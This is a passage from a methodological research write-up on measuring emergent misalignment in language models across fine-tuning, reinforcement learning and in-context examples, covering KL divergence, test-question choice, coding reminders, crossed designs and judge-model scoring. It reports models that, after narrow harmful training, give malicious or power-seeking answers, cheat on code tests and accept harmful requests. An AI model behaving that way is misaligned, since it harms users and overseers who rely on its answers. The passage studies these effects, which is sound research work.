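Matching routes is safer at in-domain rates in the middle of the range, perhaps between 20% and 90%. With reinforcement learning, a model can pass through these rates in a few steps, so researchers need to save checkpoints often while the behavior is increasing quickly. With in-context examples, models that refuse or become incoherent may never reach even a moderate rate.

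### Misalignment that appears after the task is learned

In Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code runs, misalignment appeared after 93% of the task learning on average. They measured task learning relative to where each run ended, so a model reaches 100% when its code is as insecure as it will be at the end of the run, even if half of that code is still secure. The late appearance of misalignment therefore does not necessarily conflict with a line on which the rates of insecure code and misalignment rise together.

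Suppose a model's in-domain rate rises from 5% to 95% during training. At 93% progress through that rise, the rate is 88.7%. On the invented line, the out-of-domain rate would already be 42% at that point and would rise only to 51% by the end, so misalignment would not appear late.

With a steeper line (intercept −4, slope 1.5), the out-of-domain rate is 1.4% at 93% progress and 6% at the end of the run. If the in-domain rate then rose to 99%, the out-of-domain rate would be 30%. Small gains in the in-domain rate near 100% are large on the probit scale, so misalignment can seem to appear suddenly after a model has learned the task, even though the two rates follow one straight line throughout.

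This explanation may be correct, but it requires an unusually steep slope. Mukherjee and colleagues quote slopes from 0.16 to 0.82 for training the whole model on unsafe advice. They did not train on insecure code, which could have a steeper slope because it is further from the test questions. Reckless medical advice is closer to those questions, and it produced misalignment much earlier in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments.

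DeepSeek-V3.1 is harder to explain. In one run, it reached 100% task progress by step 8, but its misalignment appeared only later. No line relating the in-domain and out-of-domain rates can account for a change in the second while the first stays the same. Either the model's misbehavior became broader without further learning of the coding task, or its score on that task had reached a ceiling that hid further learning. Researchers could test the second possibility with coding requests on which the model still sometimes writes secure code, or by tracking the probability it assigns to insecure answers.

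Training loss, which tracked misalignment in most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, has no such ceiling. But it isn't a fair way to match fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, because only the fine-tuned model was trained to reproduce the exact wording of the training answers.

The choice of out-of-domain test matters here too. Schreiber and Goldstein also used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. TruthfulQA results had an average correlation of 0.62 with task progress, compared with 0.07 for their main alignment test. The low correlation on the main test is partly to be expected, because most of the runs in the average never became misaligned on it. Still, some kinds of misbehavior may follow the in-domain rate more closely than others.

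### Measuring distance with KL divergence

The in-domain rate captures one behavior. KL divergence captures any change in the probabilities of a model's answers. Let π₀ be the starting model and π the model after the intervention. For a prompt x,

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = average of [log π₀(y | x) − log π(y | x)]

where the average is over answers y that the starting model writes. The result is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. It grows when the changed model assigns low probability to answers that the starting model often gives.

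This is the forward KL divergence. The reverse version, KL(π ‖ π₀), averages over answers from the changed model, and the two can differ a lot. Suppose the intervention raises the share of bad answers from 1% to 50% and changes nothing else. The forward divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.50) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.50) ≈ 0.64 nats

while the reverse divergence is about 1.61 nats. A paper therefore has to state which direction it used.

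Researchers can calculate the forward version for all three routes in the same way:

1. Choose a shared set of prompts and let the starting model answer each one several times, without any in-context examples.
2. Add up the log-probabilities that the starting model assigns to the tokens of each answer.
3. Do the same for the changed model. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, use the new weights and the same prompt. For in-context examples, use the original weights and place the examples before the prompt.
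4. Subtract the second total from the first and average over all the answers.

The starting model must sample from its full distribution, since settings that exclude unlikely tokens would bias the estimate. Researchers also need the log-probability of every token, which many commercial models don't provide. Total divergence is usually larger for longer answers, so a paper should also give the average answer length or the divergence per token.

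Two models can have the same KL divergence from the starting model but misbehave to different degrees. If the harmful examples are short and blunt, a model may start writing short, blunt answers to everything. This increases its KL divergence even if the answers are harmless.

The distance a model must move also depends on where it starts. A proof in *RL's Razor* implies that if a model gives a rewarded answer with probability p, it must move by at least −ln p, in reverse KL divergence, before it always gives one. This minimum is 4.6 nats if p is 1%, and 6.9 nats if safety training has reduced p to 0.1%. If researchers matched these two models on distance, the safety-trained one might show less of the narrow behavior. Matching on distance is therefore most useful when all the routes start from the same model.

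### Does distance predict side effects?

The best evidence for using KL divergence this way comes from research on forgetting, the loss of existing abilities when a model learns a new task. *RL's Razor* compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, science questions and tool use. At the same accuracy on the new task, GRPO preserved the model's other abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning did.

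To find out why, the researchers used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. It learned to classify handwritten digits as even or odd by answering with a digit, and any digit of the correct parity counted as right. They measured how much it forgot about classifying clothes. Forgetting followed the same curve for both training methods when they plotted it against forward KL divergence on the new task, with an R² of 0.96. R² was only 0.34 when they used the total change in the weights instead.

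They then worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to where it started, and fine-tuned it on those. It forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning, so in this setting the answers the network learned to give mattered more than the training method. In the language models, distance from the starting model was less closely related to forgetting, with an R² of 0.71.

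On the science questions, the researchers tested two on-policy and two off-policy methods, with one of each pair learning from wrong answers. Both on-policy methods stayed closer to the starting model than the off-policy methods did, so the difference did not depend on learning from wrong answers. A likely reason is that on-policy training makes some of the model's existing answers more common, whereas off-policy training can pull the model toward answers it would rarely give.

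Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but in their results forgetting was less closely related to KL divergence. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and an arithmetic puzzle. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between forward KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, or an R² of about 0.27 for a linear fit. The table gives their results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points.

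| Training method | Instruction following: KL / forgetting | General knowledge: KL / forgetting | Arithmetic: KL / forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's answers | 61.1 / 26.2 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the starting model's own correct answers | 52.4 / 6.9 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 796.7 / 25.3 |
| GRPO | 2.6 / 1.6 | 4.1 / 0.3 | 70.6 / −0.6 |

Within each task, GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. But the pattern doesn't hold across tasks. GRPO on arithmetic moved the model further than either kind of fine-tuning on instruction following, yet caused no forgetting. It doesn't always hold between the two kinds of fine-tuning either. On general knowledge, the one with the smaller divergence caused more forgetting. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so noise may explain some of this. A twentyfold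 difference between tasks is more likely to come from the tasks themselves, for instance because their answers differ in length.

Their GRPO runs also included a penalty on KL divergence, which would directly lower the divergence. Removing the penalty made little difference to the trade-off between learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. *RL's Razor* used no such penalty, so the penalty can't be the whole reason for the smaller divergence.

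### From forgetting to misalignment

Neither study measured emergent misalignment. Chen and colleagues' forgetting score includes two safety tests, but it averages them with tests of math and other abilities. The new tasks were also harmless. Forgetting differs from misalignment because a misaligned model may keep all its abilities and use them differently.

Both studies also measured KL divergence on the task the model was learning, which is weak evidence about its answers on other subjects. Reinforcement learning on bad medical advice might find the model closest to the original that gives such advice, and that model might still be malicious on every other subject. This is a serious possibility because *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that becoming bad in general is a more efficient solution than becoming bad in one domain.

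The closest evidence on misalignment comes from experiments that keep a model close to the starting model by penalizing KL divergence during fine-tuning. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that these penalties suppress emergent misalignment but also make it harder for a model to learn harmless tasks that differ from its usual behavior. The result doesn't show that two models at the same distance from the starting model will be equally misaligned.

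The in-domain rate is a better quantity to match across routes than KL divergence from the starting model, because it measures the behavior that researchers meant to induce. KL divergence is still useful, particularly if it is calculated separately for in-domain and unrelated prompts. Suppose fine-tuning and reinforcement learning reach the same in-domain rate, but fine-tuning changes the answers to unrelated prompts much more. If the fine-tuned model is no more misaligned out of domain, the extra divergence probably comes from changes in style or lost abilities.

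## Shared test questions and the context in which they are asked

Two routes with the same in-domain rate can still be hard to compare, because the out-of-domain rate depends on which questions researchers ask and what else is in the prompt.

### Eight questions or 48

The insecure-code GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the eight selected questions and 6% of the time on the 48 fixed in advance, but the two sets cover different topics. Most of the eight ask for the model's opinions or wishes, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The 48 cover creative writing, vulnerable users, problems with humans and medical advice, according to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026). If the two sets don't overlap, the model's rate across all 56 questions would be 8%.

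If the misalignment rate on one question in an eight-question test rises from 0% to 60%, and the others stay the same, the average rises by 7.5 points. A larger dose can also raise the rate on one question while lowering it on another. Dubiński and colleagues varied the share of insecure code in GPT-4o's training data and tested the models with a coding-related system prompt. The average misalignment rate rose steadily with that share, but when they asked what one thing the model would wish for, the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check this, they trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the low point did not overlap.

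The size of the measured effect also depends on the kind of test. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code, misbehavior rose by 23.1 percentage points on a deception test, 19.5 on TruthfulQA and 13.4 on their main alignment test.

Low rates of misaligned answers to the eight questions are especially hard to interpret. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one model on aesthetic preferences and another on scatological ones, neither of which is malicious, yet 5.9% and 4.5% of the models' coherent answers counted as misaligned. They compare these rates with the 4.0% that other researchers found after training on misaligned code. A rate of about 5% is therefore weak evidence that harmful training data made a model malicious.

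A control model trained on good answers to the same questions helps rule out other causes. Domingues and colleagues trained such controls for 12 of their 13 datasets and found almost no increase in misbehavior. Their test has 3,202 items, about 400 for each kind of misbehavior, so one odd question has little influence on the result.

### Distance from the training data

Fine-tuned models misbehave more on questions that resemble their training data. Li, Dai and colleagues measured this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* with prompts that people had sent to chatbots on the site Chatbot Arena. They proceeded as follows:

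1. They gave 2,000 of these prompts to a small model with an instruction to be evil, and kept the 822 that drew a clearly evil answer.
2. They ran each remaining prompt through the starting model and recorded its internal activations in a middle layer at the prompt's last token.
3. They did the same for the training prompts, averaged the results, and calculated each test prompt's distance from that average as 1 minus the cosine similarity.
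4. They fine-tuned the model on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and had GPT-5.4 score its answers for evilness from 0 to 100.
5. They sorted the test prompts by distance, put them in groups of up to 20, and compared each group's distance with its average score.

Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73. Before fine-tuning it averaged −0.07, so the pattern isn't only due to some questions drawing evil answers from any model.

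The figure of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the result for one question, because averaging 20 prompts removes much of the variation between them. Li and colleagues also reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, though many other layers showed the same pattern. The correlation also depends on how distance is measured. For a Gemma model trained on insecure code, straight-line distance gave a correlation with the opposite sign, apparently because it mostly reflected the size of the activations.

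Another possible explanation is that the nearby prompts are more open-ended, which gives the model more freedom to answer badly. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts were closer to the training data, so the two explanations are hard to separate. For insecure code, open-ended prompts were no closer to the training data, yet misbehavior still fell with distance from it.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found a similar pattern with the 44 questions that Wang and colleagues had used. They trained models on wrong advice about cars, careers or education and divided the questions into three groups: everyday interpersonal advice, safety and harm, and persona and worldview. The models gave more misaligned answers to the safety questions, many of which are requests for advice. The persona and worldview questions were least like the training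 data.

Five of the original eight questions are in the persona and worldview group, three in the everyday advice group and none in the safety group. Using the 44 questions instead of the eight therefore adds many of the questions that models trained on bad advice are most likely to fail.

This could help explain why Wang and colleagues found more misalignment from bad advice than from insecure code on the 44 questions. They attribute the difference to how they generated the advice data. But the advice data also resemble the test questions more than the code does, and their results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

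### The same content in another format

Li and colleagues tested the effect of format directly by rewriting three training datasets while keeping their content. They turned bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences into requests for code, with the original answer inside a Python function. They turned the insecure-code examples into questions and answers about programming choices. Misalignment on the original test questions fell by an average of 52.5%.

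The misalignment rate fell for every dataset, including the insecure code rewritten as advice. If similarity to the test questions were the whole explanation, making the code data more like them should have increased misalignment. Rewriting may have weakened the effect in another way, such as by making the harmful intent less obvious. The experiment is good evidence that format matters, but weaker evidence that similarity to the test questions is the reason.

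A comparison between routes therefore has to match the format of the harmful content as well as the content itself. If one team fine-tunes a model on bad medical advice in chat format and another puts the same advice in a prompt as Python functions, the format could account for much of the difference in their results.

### Topic, task and room for a bad answer

The grid of topics and tasks that Askin and colleagues built shows in more detail which questions are close to the training data. For each combination of topic and task, they wrote 4,100 training prompts and 400 test prompts. They also tested each model, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on 240 broader prompts that covered 29 topics and were balanced across the four tasks.

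Misalignment was usually highest when the test task matched the training task. For example, a model trained on bad tutoring misbehaved much more on tutoring prompts than one trained on bad critiques, whatever the topic. Training on bad advice also led to a lot of misalignment in tutoring, and vice versa, possibly because in both tasks the model can tell the user directly what to do.

Askin and colleagues found the same pattern with artificial tasks whose similarity they could control. Misalignment remained substantial when they changed the topic but kept the task, and fell sharply when they changed the task, even between similar topics.

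Some prompts also leave little room for a coherent bad answer. A question about a risky investment allows plausible but harmful advice, while it is hard to summarize a math passage in a misaligned way without writing nonsense. Askin and colleagues asked a language model to rate how much room each prompt left for such an answer, as low, medium or high, from the prompt alone. After fine-tuning, misaligned answers were more common on prompts with higher ratings.

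A low rate of misalignment on summarization could mean that misalignment did not spread to that task, or that the prompts gave it little chance to appear. Comparing several models on the same prompts helps distinguish the two. If every misaligned model has a low rate on a prompt, the prompt is probably the reason. If only models trained on other tasks have low rates, the difference between those tasks and summarization is a better explanation.

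Researchers could also remove prompts that leave no room for misbehavior, as Li and colleagues did when they kept 822 of their 2,000. But this filter could favor the in-context route, because it selects prompts on which a prompted model misbehaves. For this reason, Li and colleagues returned to the unfiltered set when they compared fine-tuned models with prompted ones.

These results also show a problem with the usual way of choosing out-of-domain questions. Domingues and colleagues filter test items only by subject, so a model trained on bad medical advice is still asked for financial advice, which is the same task in a different subject. Researchers can check for a narrow habit of giving bad advice by reporting results separately for questions that share the training task and those that don't.

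### How the mix of questions can reverse a ranking

Suppose one team puts examples of bad advice in a model's prompt, and another fine-tunes the same model on insecure code. The table gives invented misalignment rates for two kinds of question and for two tests that mix them.

| Test questions | In-context bad advice | Fine-tuning on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 40% | 10% |
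| Questions about the model's opinions | 5% | 25% |
| Three-quarters advice, one-quarter opinions | 31% | 14% |
| One-quarter advice, three-quarters opinions | 14% | 21% |

The in-context route looks more than twice as harmful on the test that is mostly advice questions, but less harmful on the test that is mostly opinion questions. The models are the same in both tests, and asking more questions in the same proportions wouldn't remove this difference. The best remedy is to use the same harmful content, in the same format, for every route. Researchers should also choose the proportions in advance and report the rate for each kind of question.

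Some differences in distance will remain. Eight examples may not be typical of a dataset of 6,000, and in reinforcement learning the model's own answers may drift from the format used in the other routes.

Li and colleagues' comparison illustrates why distance has to be measured separately for each route. They gave four starting models eight evil answers to the original eight questions as in-context examples, and compared these models with versions fine-tuned on insecure code. They also tested the starting models with an instruction to be evil.

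| Method | Average correlation of evilness with distance | Average evilness score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 | 27.7 |
| Instruction to be evil | −0.08 | 49.9 |
| Eight evil examples in the prompt | +0.43 | 17.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does something different from giving the model a general evil persona. But they apparently measured distance from the insecure code in all three cases, even though the in-context examples contained no code. Prompts far from the code may have been close to those examples, which could explain the positive correlation. Measuring each prompt's distance from the in-context examples would show whether in-context misbehavior also decreases as prompts get further from the examples that induced it.

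### Testing with and without a reminder

Even when the test questions are identical, in-context learning has an advantage in producing misalignment because the harmful examples are still in the prompt when the model answers. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning has to generalize the behavior to a conversation that may not resemble its training at all.

A fine-tuned model can give misaligned answers much more often when the prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues note that misalignment in the original insecure-code GPT-4o rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled a coding task.

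The difference was larger still when they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat answers. They varied the share of insecure code, then asked the original eight questions in two ways. In one condition, the model was given only the question. In the other, a system prompt that didn't mention security or harm told it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

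| Model | Share of insecure code | Question alone | With the coding system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

These figures are averages over three training runs per mixture. If in-context examples made GPT-4o give misaligned answers 10% of the time, the 20% mixture would look far safer than those examples on the standard test but more than twice as harmful with the coding prompt.

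The reminder doesn't have to involve code. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on recipes in which fish dishes contained poison and all other dishes were safe. They then asked ordinary questions and matching versions with a maritime theme. After training on 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question added "in the maritime industry". When asked about boredom on a fishing trip, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, compared with none for the version about a road trip.

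The effect of a reminder depends on its wording and on the model's later training. Code templates had a larger effect on GPT-4o than a note saying that the user was a Python programmer. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chat answers, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, even with the coding prompt. A study should therefore try more than one kind of reminder.

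There is less evidence for reinforcement learning, which Dubiński and colleagues did not test. They describe an experiment in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. The training removed misalignment on chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the models worked as agents.

By contrast, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports cheating rates of 42 to 55% after reinforcement learning across all the prompts tested. The range is fairly narrow, but these rates measure the cheating itself rather than misbehavior on unrelated questions.

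### A crossed design

To separate the effect of the route from the effect of the test prompt, researchers need to test every model in every context. Zhao and colleagues did this for system prompts. They chose 15 prompts and four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins or cheating on code tests. For two starting models, they fine-tuned a separate version for each combination, 120 in all, and tested each version under every prompt. They measured how closely a behavior stayed tied to its training prompt as

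narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

A model that mentions goblins in 90% of answers under its training prompt and in 30% under the other prompts has a narrowness of 60 percentage points.

Behaviors that a model learned under a prompt like "You are a helpful assistant" tended to spread widely, while those it learned under more unusual prompts often stayed limited to those prompts. Zhao and colleagues compared the starting model's activations under each training prompt with its activations under the default prompt. The further apart the two sets of activations were, the narrower the behavior tended to be, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. A comparison of routes should therefore use the same system prompt for fine-tuning, for reinforcement learning and around the in-context examples. Otherwise one route could look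 narrower only because of its system prompt.

The same approach can compare all three routes. In the table, "trained" means either fine-tuned or trained through reinforcement learning, so a full experiment needs five models: the starting model and two versions for each training route. Each cell describes what its misalignment rate would measure.

| Model | Question alone | Question in the training format | Question after harmless examples | Question after harmful examples |
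|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Baseline | Effect of the format | Effect of extra text on the same subject | In-context route |
| Trained on harmful behavior | Misalignment without a reminder | Misalignment with a reminder | Reminder combined with good behavior to copy | Training and in-context examples combined |
| Trained on harmless behavior | Effect of training in general | Effect of training and format | Harmless training and harmless examples combined | Effect of harmful examples after harmless training |

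The harmless examples should be correct answers to the same questions as the harmful ones, in the same format and of the same length in tokens. A longer prompt can change a model's answers by itself, and Gemini's misalignment fell when Liu and colleagues added more finance examples. The in-context effect is then

rate after harmful examples − rate after harmless examples

for the starting model. The corresponding effect of fine-tuning with a reminder is

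rate after harmful training − rate after harmless training

with both models answering in the training format. Researchers can calculate the effect of reinforcement learning in the same way.

The starting model needs to be tested in every context because some prompts cause misbehavior without any training. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and it accepted all of them, including under a system prompt that encouraged acceptance. The untrained model already accepted 76.1% under the same system prompt. Without that comparison, the 100% rate could be attributed entirely to training.

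Harmless examples have two opposing effects on a trained model. Their questions resemble the training questions, which can bring out misalignment, but they also include good answers for the model to copy. If a trained model shows little misalignment after harmless examples, the good answers may have suppressed it. The column with only the training format avoids this problem because it contains no answers. For a model trained on medical advice, the format could be a short introduction like those in the training questions.

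The wording of the test questions should also be identical in every cell. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the original eight questions and sampled 30 answers to each version. The added tokens barely changed the meaning, but evilness scores for the same question varied by an average of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. An accidental formatting difference between routes could therefore be mistaken for a difference in misalignment. Testing several paraphrases of each question in every cell would make this less likely.

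### Cells without an in-context counterpart

Only fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can produce a harmful model that is then tested on the question alone. Without its examples, an in-context model is just the starting model, so its misalignment returns to the baseline by definition. Testing on the question alone can show whether training leaves lasting misalignment, which matters for safety, but not whether training spreads misbehavior more broadly than in-context examples do.

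Some conditions give a harmfully trained model a cue from its training without showing it bad behavior. These also have no exact in-context counterpart. A fine-tuned model may misbehave when it sees only a code template, but with in-context examples, the same examples supply both the cue and the bad behavior, so removing the behavior leaves a harmless control.

Researchers can still vary how closely the test question resembles the in-context examples, by asking it in the same format or a different one, or by putting several unrelated, harmless exchanges between the examples and the question. If misalignment falls as the resemblance weakens, in-context misbehavior also depends on matching context. But the harmful examples remain in the prompt, so even the test with the least resemblance isn't equivalent to asking a fine-tuned model the question alone.

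The closest match is between the starting model prompted with harmful examples and a trained model prompted in its training format. Both prompts contain a cue from the domain used to induce misalignment, and each model has its own harmless control. The cues still differ in strength, because only the in-context prompt shows the bad behavior. Giving the trained model the harmful examples as well would equalize the prompts, but its misalignment would then come from both its training and the examples.

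## Judge models, coherence filters and the counting of answers

Even when researchers test every route with the same questions in the same context, the reported rates depend on how they score and count the answers. In one of Nadaf's experiments, the same 700 answers gave a misalignment rate of 45.4%, 50.4% or 58.3%. The rate depended on whether the calculation left out answers on subjects close to the harmful training data, and on whether it averaged over questions or over individual answers.

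### From an answer to a rate

Most studies get from a model's answers to a published rate in five steps:

1. The model answers each question one or more times, usually with enough randomness that the answers differ.
2. A judge model reads each question and answer and gives one or more scores.
3. A rule turns the scores into a label, such as "misaligned".
4. Another rule settles what happens to garbled text, refusals and answers that miss the question.
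5. The researchers average over answers, questions and training runs.

Studies differ at every step after the first.

| Study | Judge's output | What counts as misaligned | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Alignment and coherence, each 0 to 100 | Alignment below 30 and coherence of at least 50 | Stay in the total as not misaligned |
| Nadaf | Alignment and coherence, each 0 to 100 | The same rule, after removing answers close to the training domain | Stay in the total as not misaligned |
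| Wang and colleagues | Evil intent from 1 to 5, or a label for an invalid answer | A score of 4 or 5 | Replaced by a new sample |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Alignment, 0 to 10 | No cut-off in the main analysis, which compares average scores | Completions marked as code are left out |
| Jose and Stastny | Eight scores per conversation, plus yes-or-no labels in two scenarios | No single cut-off; the result is an average of ten scores | Coherence is not part of the score |

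Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition of misalignment than the original insecure-code study. An answer counts as misaligned only if it shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or promotes something illegal or unethical. If the question asks what the model would do as ruler of the world, wanting power counts only if the model would seek or use it harmfully. A cut-off of 4 on their scale has no equivalent on a scale of 0 to 100, so converting between the two requires scoring the same answers on both scales.

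The researchers' rule for invalid answers may also help explain why subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers, which they discarded and replaced with new samples. Some of the discarded answers might have counted as misaligned under another rubric.

Average scores measure something different from the share of misaligned answers. A model that scores 10 out of 10 on nine answers and 0 on the tenth has the same average as a model that scores 9 every time, but only the first gives a clearly misaligned answer. Schreiber and Goldstein found that whether they used average scores or the share of scores below 3, they reached the same classification for all 23 training runs they compared. The choice of measure still affects the size of the effect. On the original eight questions, insecure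 code lowered GPT-4o's average alignment by 11.7 points out of 100 compared with secure code, while the share of misaligned answers was 7.5% with insecure code and 0.2% with secure code.

The scores from the automated audits in Jose and Stastny's study are even less like a rate. The auditor model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked from 101 scenario descriptions. The judge scored eight behaviors, several of which overlap, such as "concerning", "concerning with no mitigating factors" and "needs attention", so one bad conversation can raise several scores. A combined score of 0.40 therefore doesn't mean that 40% of conversations went wrong. The researchers also chose these behaviors partly because their scores differed between models, which makes differences easier to detect but could exaggerate them. Because the auditor responds to what the model says, two models given the same scenario can end up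 in quite different conversations. Such audits can find misbehavior that single questions miss, but their scores can't be compared directly with a rate from the 44 or 64 questions used for the other routes.

### What to do with incoherent answers

A judge model may give garbled text a low alignment score because it isn't a good answer, so a damaged model can look misaligned if there is no coherence filter. Researchers who use a filter have to choose whether to divide the number of misaligned answers by the total number of answers or by the number of coherent ones.

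| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent answers | 40 | 5 |
| Coherent and misaligned | 18 | 19 |
| Coherent and aligned | 42 | 76 |
| Misaligned share of coherent answers | 18 / 60 = 30% | 19 / 95 = 20% |
| Misaligned share of all answers | 18 / 100 = 18% | 19 / 100 = 19% |

Route A looks clearly worse than route B if we count only coherent answers, but slightly better if we count all answers. The misaligned share of all answers measures how often a user would receive a coherent, harmful answer. The misaligned share of coherent answers better reflects the model's underlying tendencies, but only if the garbled answers would have been misaligned about as often as the others, which we can't check. If all the garbled answers had been coherent, route A's rate could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, because 40 of its answers were garbled, and route B's from 19% to 24%.

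In one test, Liu and colleagues instructed Gemini to follow the behavior in a set of retrieved financial documents and collected 256 answers to 64 broad questions. The coherence filter removed 102 answers, and 7 of the remaining 154 were misaligned, which is 4.5% of coherent answers and 2.7% of all answers. Without the filter, 33 of the 256 answers (12.9%) had low alignment scores, so most of the low-scoring answers had failed the filter. The judge tends to exclude more answers for incoherence than human graders do.

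The gap can become very large when an intervention is strong enough to damage the model. Nadaf added a misaligned persona direction to a model's internal activations at increasing strengths. At one strength, 98.1% of answers were coherent and 45.4% of all answers were misaligned. At the next strength, only 4.7% of answers were coherent, and 87.4% of those were misaligned, but the rate across all answers fell to 5.4%, which could be mistaken for a recovery.

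Resampling, as in Wang and colleagues' study, gives a third result. Suppose a model answers two questions 50 times each. On one, 10 answers are coherent and 8 of those are misaligned. On the other, all 50 are coherent and 5 are misaligned. The misaligned share is 13% of all answers and 22% of coherent ones. If the researchers resample until they have 50 coherent answers to each question, the expected rates are 80% and 10%, which average 45%. Resampling weights both questions equally, whereas pooling the coherent answers gives little weight to the question that produced more garbled text.

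The treatment of refusals matters just as much. The two-score rule normally counts a polite refusal as a coherent, aligned answer, which lowers the misalignment rate. Wang and colleagues discard refusals and sample again. If a model refuses half the questions and misbehaves on half of the rest, its rate is 25% under the two-score rule and about 50% with resampling. The choice of rule could bias a comparison between routes, since long lists of harmful in-context examples often make models refuse.

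The simplest remedy is to publish the number of answers in each category (misaligned, aligned, refused, off-topic and garbled) for each question and route. Readers can then calculate whichever rate they need. When less than 5% of answers are incoherent, dropping them barely changes the misalignment rate. For example, a rate of 19% among all answers is at most 20% among coherent answers.

### How well judges agree

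Liu and colleagues made the most thorough check of a judge model against human graders. They took 80 answers from each of four conditions, which presented finance or sports advice either as behavior to continue or as documents. Two people graded all 320 answers without knowing the condition, and a third settled their six disagreements about misalignment. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the final human labels on 96.9% of answers.

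Most of the answers were aligned, so two graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance agreement is about 75.8%, which gives κ = 0.871. The two people agreed with each other slightly better, at 0.924.

Most of the judge's errors were misaligned answers that it missed. It flagged 40 of the 47 answers that people called misaligned (a sensitivity of 0.851) and cleared 270 of the 273 that they called aligned (a specificity of 0.989).

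Other studies report weaker agreement. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports a rank correlation of 0.60 between GPT-5.4's evilness scores and the researchers' own scores on 200 answers. Rank correlation measures how closely two graders agree on the order of the answers. GPT-5.4's scores also had an average rank correlation of 0.60 with those of two other judge models on 1,000 answers. That is good enough for comparing averages over many answers, but two judges could easily put a single answer on different sides of a cut-off.

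Schreiber and Goldstein compared two judge models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini, on 100 completions. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.63, just below the usual minimum of 0.667. GPT-4.1-mini gave the lowest or highest possible score to 81% of completions, compared with 39% for Haiku. It also gave lower scores on average, 3.2 against 4.4 out of 10, so an average score from one judge can't be compared with an average from the other. Haiku gave identical scores in three repeated runs to 94% of completions, but this consistency doesn't show that its scores were accurate.

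These three figures don't show that Opus is the best judge, because they use different statistics and samples. Half of the answers in the check on Opus came from the document conditions, where people found only one misaligned answer in 160, so many of the decisions were easy. A third of the completions in the check on Haiku had middling scores, and such completions are probably the hardest to grade.

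Agreement between judge models is also weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models may make the same mistakes. This is a particular concern when the judge is closely related to the model it grades. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, and Nadaf used one Qwen2.5 model to grade another. Wang and colleagues also checked by hand that most high-scoring answers from the models they called misaligned were malicious. This check guards against false positives but doesn't show how many misaligned answers the judge missed.

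### Correcting for judge error

If we know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, we can estimate the true rate from the observed one. The judge flags most of the misaligned answers and a few of the aligned ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

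In Liu and colleagues' human check, the judge flagged 27.5% of the answers that followed finance examples. The corrected rate is

(0.275 + 0.989 − 1) / (0.851 + 0.989 − 1) = 0.264 / 0.840 ≈ 31%

which is very close to the human figure of 31.3%.

This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the error rates came from the same 320 answers. The correction therefore has to reproduce the overall human rate across the four conditions, but it can still be wrong for individual conditions. After sports examples, the judge and the human graders both called 26.3% of answers misaligned, because the judge's misses and false alarms canceled out. The correction changes the judge's rate to 30.0%, which makes it less accurate.

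The error rates are also uncertain. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 0.732 to 0.953 because the estimate rests on 47 misaligned answers. As sensitivity rises across that range, the corrected finance rate falls from 37% to 28%, even if we know the specificity exactly.

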